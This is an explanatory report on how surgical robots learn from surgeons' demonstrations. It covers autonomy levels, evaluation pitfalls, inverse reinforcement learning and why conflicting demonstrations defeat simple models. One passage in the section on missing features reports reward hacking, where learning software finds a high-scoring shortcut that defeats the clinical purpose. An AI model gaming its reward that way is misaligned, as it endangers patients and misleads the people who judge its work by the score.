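# Learning surgical technique from demonstrations: how robots infer it from surgeons' data, and how often they still fail

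## Surgical robots, demonstrations and levels of autonomy

In robotic surgery, motorised arms hold the instruments, and a surgeon almost always steers the arms from start to finish. Surgeons used the best-known system, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to a company figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also record surgeons at work and use these recordings, called demonstrations, to train software that carries out parts of an operation without anyone using the controls.

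### How a teleoperated robot works

The da Vinci is a robot for minimally invasive surgery, in which the surgeon works through a few small cuts, each lined with a tube called a trocar, and sees through an endoscope, a thin camera inserted through one of the trocars. In hand-held (laparoscopic) surgery, the surgeon stands at the table and grips long instruments that pass through the trocars, whereas a surgeon using a da Vinci sits at a console. The surgeon's side has two hand controllers, a stereo viewer and a tray of foot pedals, and the patient's side has three arms for instruments and one for the endoscope (D'Ettorre, Mariani and colleagues, 2021, *Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research*).

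Software reads the position of the hand controllers and moves the instruments to match, usually on a smaller scale. *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017) used a research version of the robot with a scaling factor of three, to mimic the clinical machine's setting for fine work. Three centimetres of hand movement became one centimetre at the instrument. The surgeons in the study felt no force from the tissue, as on the clinical robot of the time. A clutch pedal disconnects the hand controllers from the robot's arms so that the surgeon can move back to a comfortable position. Each instrument pivots about the point where it passes through the body wall, and the robot has to hold that point still while the tip moves. Such remote control is called teleoperation. According to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a da Vinci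 cannot act without a human operator's input.

To do any of this, the computer must continuously track the positions of the hand controllers and of every joint in each arm. Saving these measurements produces kinematic data, a record of the instruments' positions, angles and jaw openings over time, as a by-product of operating. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed record of seven surgeons working on gallbladders attached to pig livers. The system logged the arms and hand controllers 100 times a second, along with the pedals and stereo video at 60 frames a second.

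Surgery with hand-held instruments leaves only video to learn from. It made up 75.8% of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a 2012–2019 US hospital sample cited by Yee and colleagues. Software can estimate the instruments' motion from video, but the errors are large enough to matter in surgery. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported average position errors of 6.3 mm for a needle driver and 9.5 mm for curved scissors. Yee and colleagues instead fixed small sensors to the shafts of ordinary instruments. Correcting for each sensor's delay reduced the error in insertion depth from 2.69 mm to 1.36 mm. In their simulator, a policy trained on the corrected data lifted the tissue safely in 81% of runs, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the uncorrected data.

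Hospital robots produce kinematic data, but few researchers can get it. D'Ettorre and colleagues note that access once required a research agreement with Intuitive Surgical, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still name regulation and manufacturers as obstacles. Most of the experiments therefore run on the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), which Johns Hopkins University, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Intuitive Surgical launched in 2012. It is a retired first-generation da Vinci with new control electronics that let researchers read every data stream and send their own commands to the arms. By 2021 about 40 research centres had one. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (2022) reports that users generally agree the kit's kinematic and image data contain inaccuracies, and warns against relying on them without calibration.

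### Copying a movement and inferring its goal

Gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy) is a useful example because much of the research uses it. The gallbladder stores bile and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which the patient has to keep. The surgeon frees the cystic duct and the artery next to it, closes each with clips, cuts between the clips and peels the gallbladder off the liver. Oh and colleagues divide the operation into eleven steps and note that the order of some can vary from case to case.

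A demonstration of a surgical cut is a list of pairs (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on, where o is the observation at one instant and a is the movement the surgeon made next. A policy is a function π that takes an observation and returns a movement, a = π(o). For the robot that Chen and colleagues trained, o consists of the endoscope image, a second image from a camera on the instrument and a label for the task, while a consists of a small shift in position, a small rotation and a jaw angle. The simplest way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which chooses the π that minimises the total difference between its outputs and the recorded movements. Chen and colleagues trained their cutting policy on 700 recordings of a person steering scissors to a clipped tube in an artificial gallbladder.

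That procedure includes no information about bile or the purpose of the clips. The alternative is to infer what the surgeon was trying to achieve and let the robot find its own way to do it. A reward function expresses the goal as a numerical score. For this task, it might give one point for a duct cut with a clip on each side of the gap and subtract a hundred for any damage to the main bile duct. A robot that maximises this score may follow a path that no surgeon demonstrated, which is acceptable. Inferring the reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. This report uses the broader term "task model" for any explicit account of the task inferred from demonstrations, whether a reward function, a set of rules ("no cut before the clips are on") or a sequence of steps.

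A policy that only copies a surgeon's movements can do as well on familiar cases as one that has learned their goal, but the two behave differently when the situation changes, which engineers call distribution shift. In the gallbladders that Chen and colleagues class as normal, the cystic duct appears on the left of the image. They also tested on abnormal ones, where the duct and artery had swapped places or were not fully freed. A policy that had in effect learned "cut the tube on the left" would succeed on the normal cases but cut the wrong tube in some of the others. Yee and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. They left the current jaw opening out of their policy's input because, with it, the policy learned that a closed jaw should keep closing, a pattern that holds in the recordings but isn't why a surgeon closes the jaw.

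Copying movements and inferring a goal are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. A cloned policy contains no statement of a goal, but with varied enough training data its movements may follow the clips wherever they are, much as they would if it had inferred one. Only tests on changed cases can show whether the policy does this or just repeats the movements it was trained on.

### Six levels of autonomy

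Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the autonomy scale most of the field now uses, which sorts robots by how much of the work the human still does.

- Level 0, no autonomy. The instruments follow the surgeon's hands. A teleoperated robot such as the da Vinci belongs here, even when it scales the motion down.
- Level 1, robot assistance. The human keeps continuous control and the machine guides or constrains the movement. Some dental-implant robots steady the drill while the dentist holds it, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*.
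- Level 2, task autonomy. The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it. Yang and colleagues' example is a suturing robot: the surgeon marks where the stitches should go, then watches and intervenes if necessary.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot draws up a strategy, and the human chooses or approves it. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, put the TSolution One here, an orthopaedic robot whose software plans the procedure for the individual patient and which then mills the bone while the surgeon supervises.
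- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. Yang and colleagues could offer only an analogy, a "robotic resident", and Lee and colleagues found no such device among those cleared for sale in the United States.
- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. Yang and colleagues called this science fiction in 2017, and a later review, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, still lists the level as unreached.

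Authors sometimes give different level numbers to much the same machines. Lee and colleagues start their scale at Level 1 and put the da Vinci there, while Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, class most commercial systems as Level 0.

A single autonomy level also doesn't show how the robot and the surgeon divided the work. An international technical report on medical electrical equipment, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises, divides autonomy into generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. This division is often more informative for research robots. When Yee and colleagues' robot removed the appendix of a live rabbit, the policy executed the movements, but the surgeon pressed a key to select each phase and watched throughout,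 ready to take over. This arrangement is usually called shared autonomy, and it fits Level 2 best on Yang and colleagues' scale. Levels also don't measure risk. Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure, and a Level 2 robot that drills a tooth socket can do less harm than a Level 0 robot near the aorta.

### From simulator to patient

Researchers test a policy in a series of settings, each closer to a real operation and more expensive than the last. They start with a simulator because mistakes there do no damage. Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs in one, with 16 runs of 15 seconds for each design, which they could hardly have done on animals. But simulated tissue behaves as its programmers specified, and Yee and colleagues used textbook stiffness values rather than values fitted to the actual specimen.

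The next setting is usually a phantom, an artificial model of the anatomy. Phantom tests use the real arm, with its delays and imprecise joints, and real cameras. Silicone is still a poor substitute for tissue. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to grasp a surgeon's trailing thread over a silicone pad. They say they could not properly assess how gently it pulled, because the pad does not reproduce the mechanics of tissue.

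Organs removed from an animal (ex vivo) add natural variation. Pig livers vary in shape, and Oh and colleagues found that their surgeons took longer when an organ had begun to decay or when the liver and gallbladder were nearly the same colour. SRT-H, a learned policy for gallbladder surgery, is at this stage of testing. But a detached organ has no circulation, so a wrong cut does not flood the view with blood.

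Live animals bleed and breathe during surgery, and they can develop complications afterwards. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that when surgeons steered humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from anaesthetised pigs, the animal's breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept shifting the instruments' pivot points. A badly placed clip may hold for an hour but let bile leak days later, which no test on a detached organ can detect. Yee and colleagues watched their four rabbits for a week, and all survived with no gross abnormality. Human patients may also have had earlier operations, scarring or other illnesses, and their follow-up lasts years.

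Performance in one setting does not predict performance in another. The design that Yee and colleagues chose pushed too hard on a trocar in 19% of its simulated runs, but in none of 15 sessions on a rabbit cadaver. Their software for recognising the phase of the operation did worse on the cadaver, where it jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds.

### Reading a success rate

Wang and colleagues report three success rates for the same policy. In 20 trials without human help, it grasped the thread 15 times (75%). When a surgeon sewed with it and could nudge the thread by a few millimetres, as one would for a human assistant, it managed 23 of 25 stitches (92%). The surgeon sewed in rounds of five stitches, and only three of the five rounds (60%) were free of failures that broke the workflow. The first two rates differ mainly in whether a person could intervene, and the third differs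 from the second mainly in counting whole rounds instead of single stitches. Success is less likely over a longer task because every stitch has to succeed. If each stitch succeeds 92% of the time, independently of the others, five in a row succeed about 66% of the time.

The definition of the task also determines where it begins and ends. Yee and colleagues report a completed appendectomy in three of four rabbits. The surgeon had already placed the instruments, and the policy worked from the first grasp to the cut. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, so the robot failed in one of four attempts, although the policy succeeded in all three that it started. Yee and colleagues also point out that a policy that does nothing would score well on measures of harm because it never injures anything. In the simulator, they therefore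 credited only runs that lifted the tissue, reached the site and closed the jaws on it without straining a trocar.

The small number of attempts also makes success rates uncertain. Their best design succeeded in 13 of 16 simulated runs (81%), with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 93%. For success in three of four rabbits, the same formula gives an interval of 30% to 95%. Numbers this small are common with real tissue. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) ran ten real trials per task on the tabletop and three per task on pig gallbladders.

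Larger totals can also mislead when many attempts share one specimen. *EndoRSI* (2026) reports 231 attempts to steer an endoscope through pig windpipes, some of them by hand for comparison. These used six windpipes, with seven attempts per windpipe under each condition. The paper rightly treats the windpipes as the independent cases and the repeated attempts as technical repetitions, because a policy that succeeds in one easy windpipe will probably succeed in it all seven times.

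## Theory: inferring a surgeon's goal from what the surgeon does

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Usually, an engineer writes the reward function and a computer searches for the behaviour that scores best. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first stated the inverse problem formally. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving to explain why solving it is useful. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well.

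Besides the recordings, the computer needs a list of the actions the expert could have taken, a model of what each action leads to, and an assumption about how the expert chooses among them. Most of the method's problems come from that assumption.

### A worked example with three routes

The classic methods define the reward as a weighted sum, R = w·f, where f is a list of measurable features of the situation and w is a list of weights. To calculate R, you multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The engineer picks the features, and the computer finds their weights.

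Suppose a surgeon has to bring an instrument to a target near a blood vessel. Route A is 40 mm long and passes 3 mm from the vessel. Route B is 50 mm long with 6 mm of clearance, and route C is 70 mm long with 7 mm. The surgeon always takes B. With length and clearance as the two features, the reward can be written as

reward = r × clearance − length,

where r is the extra distance, in millimetres, that the surgeon would travel for one more millimetre of clearance. B scores higher than A if 6r − 50 > 3r − 40, which means r > 3.3. B scores higher than C if 6r − 50 > 7r − 70, which means r < 20. Every r between 3.3 and 20 therefore explains every recording perfectly.

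Suppose a second patient has only two possible routes. D is 45 mm long with 2 mm of clearance, and E is 60 mm long with 4 mm. E scores higher if 4r − 60 > 2r − 45, which means r > 7.5. That threshold is well inside the range of r that fits the recordings, so the recordings don't determine which route scores higher.

| Route | Length (mm) | Clearance (mm) | Reward at r = 5 | Reward at r = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
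| A (first patient) | 40 | 3 | −25 | −10 |
| B (first patient) | 50 | 6 | −20 | 10 |
| C (first patient) | 70 | 7 | −35 | 0 |
| D (second patient) | 45 | 2 | −35 | −25 |
| E (second patient) | 60 | 4 | −40 | −20 |

A robot with r = 5 and a robot with r = 10 would both copy the surgeon faithfully on the first patient. On the second patient, the robot with r = 5 would pass 2 mm from the vessel, while the robot with r = 10 would take the longer route around it.

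### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng's method adds up each feature over a whole task, usually counting later moments slightly less than earlier ones. Abbeel and Ng call a policy's average totals its feature expectations, μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ. Two policies with the same μ have the same expected total reward whatever the weights are, so a robot that matches the expert's μ does as well as the expert even if nobody knows w. The algorithm searches for such a policy.

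1. Start with any policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is close to zero.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Suppose the search on the first patient starts with route A. The surgeon's route, B, is longer than A and has more clearance, so the first weights reward both length and clearance, and the best route under them is C. The next weights have to put B ahead of both A and C. B leads A by 3r − 10 and C by 20 − r, and the smaller lead is largest when the two are equal, at r = 7.5. The best route is then B, so the search stops. But D and E tie at exactly r = 7.5, so the algorithm reproduces the surgeon's route on the first patient and can't choose between D and E on the second.

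This is consistent with what Abbeel and Ng proved. They say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, and they guarantee only that the resulting policy performs about as well as the expert in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. By their formula, with two features, about 1,750 demonstrations are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that the policy falls short of the expert by at most a tenth of the maximum possible reward. With ten features, the number is about 12,000. These are worst-case figures, and a real task may need far fewer.

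They make the fairly mild assumption that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward built from features the engineer already knows.

### The maximum-entropy model

An expert who sometimes takes A and sometimes C causes a different problem, because many mixtures of routes have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which means the one that favours no route beyond what the features require. For tasks where each action has a predictable result, this gives every trajectory the probability

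P(trajectory) = exp(w·f) / Z,

where f now stands for the trajectory's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability falls exponentially as the reward falls.

To fit the weights, the computer starts with a guess, calculates the average features the model would produce and compares them with the recorded averages. If the recordings have more clearance on average than the model produces, the computer raises the weight on clearance. It repeats this until the averages match.

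The size of the weights now matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights mean the expert picks the best option more reliably. If r = 10 and the rewards in the table are multiplied by 0.1, the model predicts that the surgeon will choose B 67% of the time, C 24% and A 9%. Without that scaling, it predicts B almost always.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which they recorded over 12 weeks. They described each road by its type, speed and number of lanes, and each junction by its turn. After learning a reward from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes that overlapped with the real ones for 79% of their length on average, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. It got at least nine tenths of the route right on 53% of the trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. This is a real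 improvement, but the model still got more than a tenth of the route wrong on nearly half the trips, even though it had the map and knew the destination.

The model's main assumption is that the expert departs from the best route at random, and that worse departures are rarer. A surgeon who always misjudges depth in the same direction violates this assumption.

### A probability for every reward

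Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical problem contains too little information to settle on one reward. They keep all the candidates and give each a probability. The calculation starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward R seemed before anyone saw the recordings. It then multiplies the prior by how well R explains each recorded action:

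P(R | recordings) ∝ P(R) × exp(α × ΣQ(s, a, R)).

Q(s, a, R) is the total reward the expert could expect under reward function R from taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards. The sum runs over all the recorded actions, and α expresses confidence in the expert. When α is large, even one action that is poor under a reward function counts heavily against that function.

Some methods for inferring an expert's goal explicitly assume that the expert is trying to earn as much reward as possible, not exploring, and that the expert's way of choosing doesn't change over time or with earlier events. Surgeons can easily break both assumptions. A surgeon may probe tissue to find out where a vessel runs, and may be more careful for the rest of the operation after an unexpected bleed. Goals can also change from one step to the next, so some researchers infer a separate reward for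 each segment of a task.

In the route example, suppose the surgeon never errs. The recordings then rule out every r outside the range but don't change the relative plausibility of the rest. If all values of r are equally plausible under the prior, there is a 75% probability that r is above 7.5 and that E is the surgeon's choice. If each doubling of r is equally plausible (so that r is as likely to lie between 4 and 8 as between 8 and 16), the probability is 55%. Both priors are reasonable, and the recordings provide no basis for choosing between them.

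Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the policy that is best for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. The average r is 11.7 under the first prior and 9.3 under the second, so the robot takes E either way. A surgeon watching would see the robot move without hesitation in both cases, though under the second prior E is only slightly more likely than not to be right. The probabilities are useful only if the robot acts on them, for example by asking the surgeon before it moves.

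The researchers tested their Bayesian method with simulated experts on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They could measure this only because they had written the true rewards themselves, which nobody can do for a surgeon.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The range of r is only part of the ambiguity. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal, and that set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. With that reward, all routes are equally good, including the surgeon's choice of B. Ziebart and colleagues mention the same degenerate solution. An algorithm therefore needs an extra rule to avoid it, such as Abbeel and Ng's widest margin, and that rule comes from the engineer, not the surgeon.

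Multiplying a reward by a positive number also changes nothing about which behaviour is best. Nor does a less obvious change called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and for each movement from situation s to situation s′ add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the factor by which later rewards count less. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the target. The robot then gains a point for each millimetre it gets closer and loses one for each millimetre it moves away. If it starts 38 mm from the target, it gains exactly 38 points in total on any route that ends there, because the gains and losses along the way cancel out. Routes A, B and C all go up by 38 and B is still the best.

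Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling can make a different behaviour optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that shaping is the only safe addition even when the engineer knows certain things about how actions lead to outcomes.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the aim is only to imitate, the inferred reward needn't match the demonstrator's intentions as long as it helps the robot imitate. A robot can use a shaped reward without harm, but someone who reads it as what surgeons value may be badly misled, because the 38 points for approaching the target look like a preference but are an artefact of the shaping. For a robot,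 the uncertainty about r is more serious than the shaping, since it leads to different behaviour as soon as the anatomy changes.

### Wrong assumptions about the surgeon

Everything so far assumes that the description of how the expert chooses is correct. Skalse and Abate argue that it never quite is, because a full account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Most methods assume, in some form, that the expert acts optimally except for random mistakes. They also usually assume that the expert is neutral towards risk, but people often are not, which is an obvious concern when a surgeon is working near a blood vessel.

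The route example shows how a small modelling choice can change the result. If the surgeon chooses B every time and the maximum-entropy model's multiplier on the rewards is fixed in advance at 1, the r that best explains the recordings is 7.8. With a multiplier of 0.1, it is 10.2. With 0.02, which describes a surgeon who chooses almost at random, it is 21.2. When r is 21.2, route C has a higher reward than route B, so the inferred reward implies that the surgeon made the wrong choice every time.

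The list of alternatives can also be wrong. Suppose another instrument was blocking route C, but the recording doesn't show it. Then we can't infer anything about the surgeon's preferences from the choice of B over C, so the upper limit of 20 no longer holds and the true r could be 50. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

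Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), whose results Skalse and Abate summarise, proved that a surgeon's reward and way of choosing actions cannot both be learned from the same recordings without further assumptions. A surgeon who perfectly pursues one reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly avoids the opposite reward, and preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones like the second. Chan and colleagues (2021), also cited by Skalse and Abate, tested many models of human behaviour and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate themselves give exact mathematical conditions for how far an expert may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Using those conditions in surgery would require measuring how surgeons depart from the models.

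### What narrows the range

More recordings help if they show different situations, but not if they repeat the same one. A hundred more operations on the first patient's anatomy would still leave r between 3.3 and 20 if the surgeon kept choosing B. Skalse and Abate also describe a result by Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed mathematically that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity.

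*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) shows how this works, though in its example a robot teaches people. A simulated robot delivers a package, losing one point per step and additional points for entering mud. In one demonstration it takes ten steps, including a two-step detour around some mud. An observer can conclude that the delivery is worth at least 10 points, because otherwise the robot would not make the trip, and that entering the mud loses at least 2, because otherwise it would not take the detour. The true values were 26 and 3. Each demonstration rules out some possible weights, and the paper builds on an algorithm that selects the fewest demonstrations that together rule out the most.

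In the route example, the second patient is informative because the surgeon's choice narrows the range of r. Choosing D would put r between 3.3 and 7.5, and choosing E would put it between 7.5 and 20. Researchers can design such cases in a simulator or with phantoms, and if each case halved the remaining range, four would reduce it to a width of about 1. But hospital recordings are limited to the anatomy of the patients treated, and unusual anatomy, which is often the most informative, is rare.

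Corrections provide the same kind of information as recorded choices. If the robot starts along D and the surgeon pushes it over to E, we can infer that r > 7.5. This inference fails if the surgeon had another reason for the correction, such as D blocking the camera. Researchers can also ask the surgeon to choose between D and E. This takes a minute and puts no patient at risk, but people do not always do what they say they would.

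Surgeons may also state preferences that the formula can't express. For example, no value of r reproduces the rule "never go closer than 3 mm", because in a weighted sum a short enough route makes up for any loss of clearance. The engineer has to add the rule as a separate limit. That limit would decide the second patient's case by ruling out D, which passes 2 mm from the vessel. All of these methods also assume that the choices come from one set of preferences, but demonstrations from several surgeons may conflict.

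### What the features leave out

A method can't infer a preference about something that isn't among its features, however much data it has. Suppose two surgeons both take route B, and one presses on the tissue several times harder than the other. Recordings of instrument positions and jaw angles would be identical for both, so any method that uses only those recordings infers the same reward. A robot that maximises this reward would not score higher by pressing gently.

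The computer can similarly mistake the surgeon's intent. The surgeon may have chosen B mainly because it gives a better view for the next step, not because it has more clearance. If the option with the better view also has more clearance in every recording, the computer infers that clearance was the reason. The mistake shows up only in a patient where the option with the better view has less clearance.

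Abbeel and Ng show that if the features leave out part of the true reward, the robot's loss compared with the expert is at most proportional to the largest value of the missing part. This limit is reassuring when the missing part is a slight preference for the middle lane, but much less so when it is the force on an artery, where the largest value is enormous.

The danger grows when a computer optimises the reward aggressively. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviews 220 studies and describes a persistent weakness called reward hacking, in which the software finds a shortcut that scores well but defeats the clinical purpose. The review found that fewer than 3% of the applied studies included explicit safety constraints, formal verification and evaluation aligned with regulations.

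### A reward recovered from arthroscopy training

Arthroscopy is keyhole surgery on joints, and trainees practise handling the camera on simulators. Ovinnikov, Beuret and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond*, used inverse reinforcement learning to score trainees on three exercises from a standard training course: centring a target in the image, looking around with an angled camera and tracing lines with a steady hand. They wanted to replace crude measures such as total time with a score learned from good performances.

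Ovinnikov and colleagues generated most of the good performances with software. They wrote a reward by hand, as a weighted sum of features, trained a virtual agent to maximise it, and used recordings of the agent as expert demonstrations. To recover a reward, they trained a classifier to distinguish the expert movements from those of a second agent, while the second agent learned to move in ways that the classifier would label as expert. The classifier's output then serves as the reward. One version of the algorithm splits this output into a reward and a shaping term of the kind described above, and they used only the reward part to score people.

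They tested the learned score on two experts and three novices who did the angled-camera exercise on the physical simulator. The experts scored 0.73 and 0.72, the novices 0.62, 0.52 and 0.37, and the virtual agent 0.99. The ranking is correct, but the learned scores differ from those of the handwritten reward by less than 0.02 for all six, so the method mostly recovered the formula that had produced its training data. The simulator's existing measure, trajectory length, already puts all six in the same order.

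A second test used recordings of people doing the line-tracing exercise with a keyboard and mouse. The learned reward scored good, intermediate and poor performances at 0.79, 0.30 and 0.17. This test grouped performances by how many subtasks each person completed, which is easier to detect than surgical skill.

The third test is closest to real surgery. Surgeons on a proficiency course had steered a camera around a simulated abdomen, and Ovinnikov and colleagues trained their method on the ten performances that the simulator had rated best. They then scored 100 performances on a part of the tour that shows the liver and a nearby ligament. The only feature was the camera's position. The learned rewards tracked the distance the camera travelled, with absolute rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.82 for the two algorithms (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The rewards' correlation with a safety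 score, based on the camera's distance from the nearest anatomy, was only 0.25. Path length may explain part of even this weaker correlation, because the safety score adds up distances over the whole path and a longer path tends to give a larger sum.

In terms of the route example, the method learned a lot about length and little about clearance. Ovinnikov and colleagues say that validating learned rewards remains an open question because no existing measure captures everything that matters in a human performance. They suggest comparing the scores with an independent expert's ratings.

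## Theory: why one model may not fit every demonstration

Suppose two surgeons operate on the first patient in the route example. One always takes route A, which is short and passes close to the vessel. The other always takes route C, which is long and has the most clearance. Route A scores highest only if r, the extra distance a surgeon would travel for one more millimetre of clearance, is at most 3.3, and route C scores highest only if r is at least 20. No single value of r explains both surgeons' choices, and more recordings of the same choices won't change that.

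### What consistency means

A task model M permits some ways of doing the task, called executions, and rules out the rest. Let L(M) be the set of executions it permits. If M is a reward function, L(M) contains the executions with the highest score. If M is a set of rules, L(M) contains every execution that breaks none of them. M is consistent with the demonstrations d₁, d₂, …, dₙ if L(M) contains all of them. If the data also include examples of what not to do, L(M) must contain none of those.

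Researchers pick M from a class of candidates, and the class may contain no consistent model, as with the two surgeons and r. A wider class may include a model that is consistent even with bad surgery. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with both surgeons, but it would also be consistent with a third surgeon who cut through the vessel.

The eleven steps of gallbladder removal can be arranged in about 40 million orders. A model that permits all of them is consistent with any recordings, but useless. A model that permits only the recorded orders is also consistent, but it rejects any surgeon who uses a new one. A consistent model is therefore informative only if it also rules out incorrect executions, and recordings of good surgery contain few of those.

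### Why demonstrations conflict

Surgeons may do the same step in different ways that work equally well. They may also act for reasons that the recording leaves out. Suppose a surgeon puts one clip instead of two on a duct that is too short for two, and the data include the number of clips but not the length of the duct. Recordings of a short duct and a longer one then show the same observation followed by different actions. No function a = π(o), which gives one action a for each observation o, can reproduce both.

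Some recordings contain mistakes. Meli and Fiorini (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Robot Task Knowledge from Raw Data*, taught a robot a training exercise from three recordings. In one, a ring fell before it reached its peg and the operator had to pick it up again. Although picking up a dropped ring is a useful skill, dropping it is not part of the task.

Sensors also add errors. The dVRK's joint sensors do not read exactly zero when a gripper is shut, so Meli and Fiorini counted any jaw angle below 22.5° as closed. An error that puts a reading even slightly on the wrong side of such a threshold mislabels what the surgeon did. Finally, the class of models may be too narrow, as with the weighted sums that could not express "never go closer than 3 mm".

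All of these causes produce recordings that are inconsistent with the model, but they need different remedies. Deleting such a recording improves the data if the cause was a sensor error, but makes them worse if the surgeon used a good but unusual technique.

### How averaging steers into the vessel

Behaviour cloning gives no warning of a conflict, because it always returns some policy. Suppose a vessel lies at position 0, half the demonstrators pass 5 mm to the left of it (−5) and half pass 5 mm to the right (+5). If the policy predicts position x, its average squared error is

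½(x + 5)² + ½(x − 5)² = x² + 25.

The error is smallest at x = 0, so the best policy by this measure steers into the vessel. Passing 5 mm to the left, as half the surgeons did, has an error of 50, twice the error at x = 0. Neither a larger network nor more demonstrations would help, since the average of the surgeons' paths would still be zero. If seven in ten surgeons pass on the left, the policy passes 2 mm to the left, closer to the vessel than any surgeon went.

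Using the absolute error instead of the squared error helps only a little. With an even split, every position from −5 to 5 has the same average error, so a policy that hits the vessel scores as well as one that copies a surgeon. With a seven-to-three split, the position with the lowest error is −5, so the policy copies the majority.

The policy averages the recorded paths only where the observations look alike. Once the instrument is clearly to the left of the vessel, all similar recordings continue on the left and the policy can follow them. Averaging is dangerous during the approach, before the paths separate. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty for a policy that plans many movements ahead. The further ahead it predicts, the more movements could be correct, and the more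 its predictions spread out. Recording whatever made the surgeons choose a side would remove the conflict. Some newer policies can also represent several techniques without averaging them.

### What examples alone cannot settle

Linguists and computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before roboticists did. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Gold, 1967) describes a learner that receives an endless series of examples from an unknown set and guesses the set after each one. The learner succeeds if its guess is eventually right and never changes again. Gold proved that if the possible sets include every finite set and at least one infinite set, no learner can succeed on every one of them from positive examples (members of the set) alone.

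For example, suppose a robot is learning how many stitches a wound can have. The true rule may be "at most n stitches", for some n, or "any number of stitches", and the recordings so far show wounds with one to six. A cautious learner guesses "at most six". If the true rule is "any number", it has to raise its limit whenever a wound with more stitches appears, and it never arrives at the true rule. A bolder learner guesses "any number" at some point. If the true limit is eight, no recording will correct that guess, because every recorded wound will have eight stitches or fewer, which "any number" also allows.

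Gold's theorem concerns identifying a model exactly from an infinite class, with examples in any order, so it doesn't show that robots cannot learn surgery from demonstrations. If the class is finite, a learner can succeed by always choosing the most restrictive model that fits the recordings so far, provided that every execution the correct model permits eventually appears in them. A robot also doesn't need the exact model to operate well on most patients.

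The bold learner's problem does apply to surgery. Recordings of acceptable surgery cannot show that a model permits too much. Something else has to rule out the actions it wrongly permits, such as an expert who labels forbidden actions, a preference for strict models, or an assumption that the surgeon would have taken a shortcut if it had been safe.

Labelled bad examples remove Gold's obstacle but lead to a computational one. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each step of a task moves it from one state to another, and it permits a sequence of steps if the last step leaves it in an accepting state. In 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of labelled sequences is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

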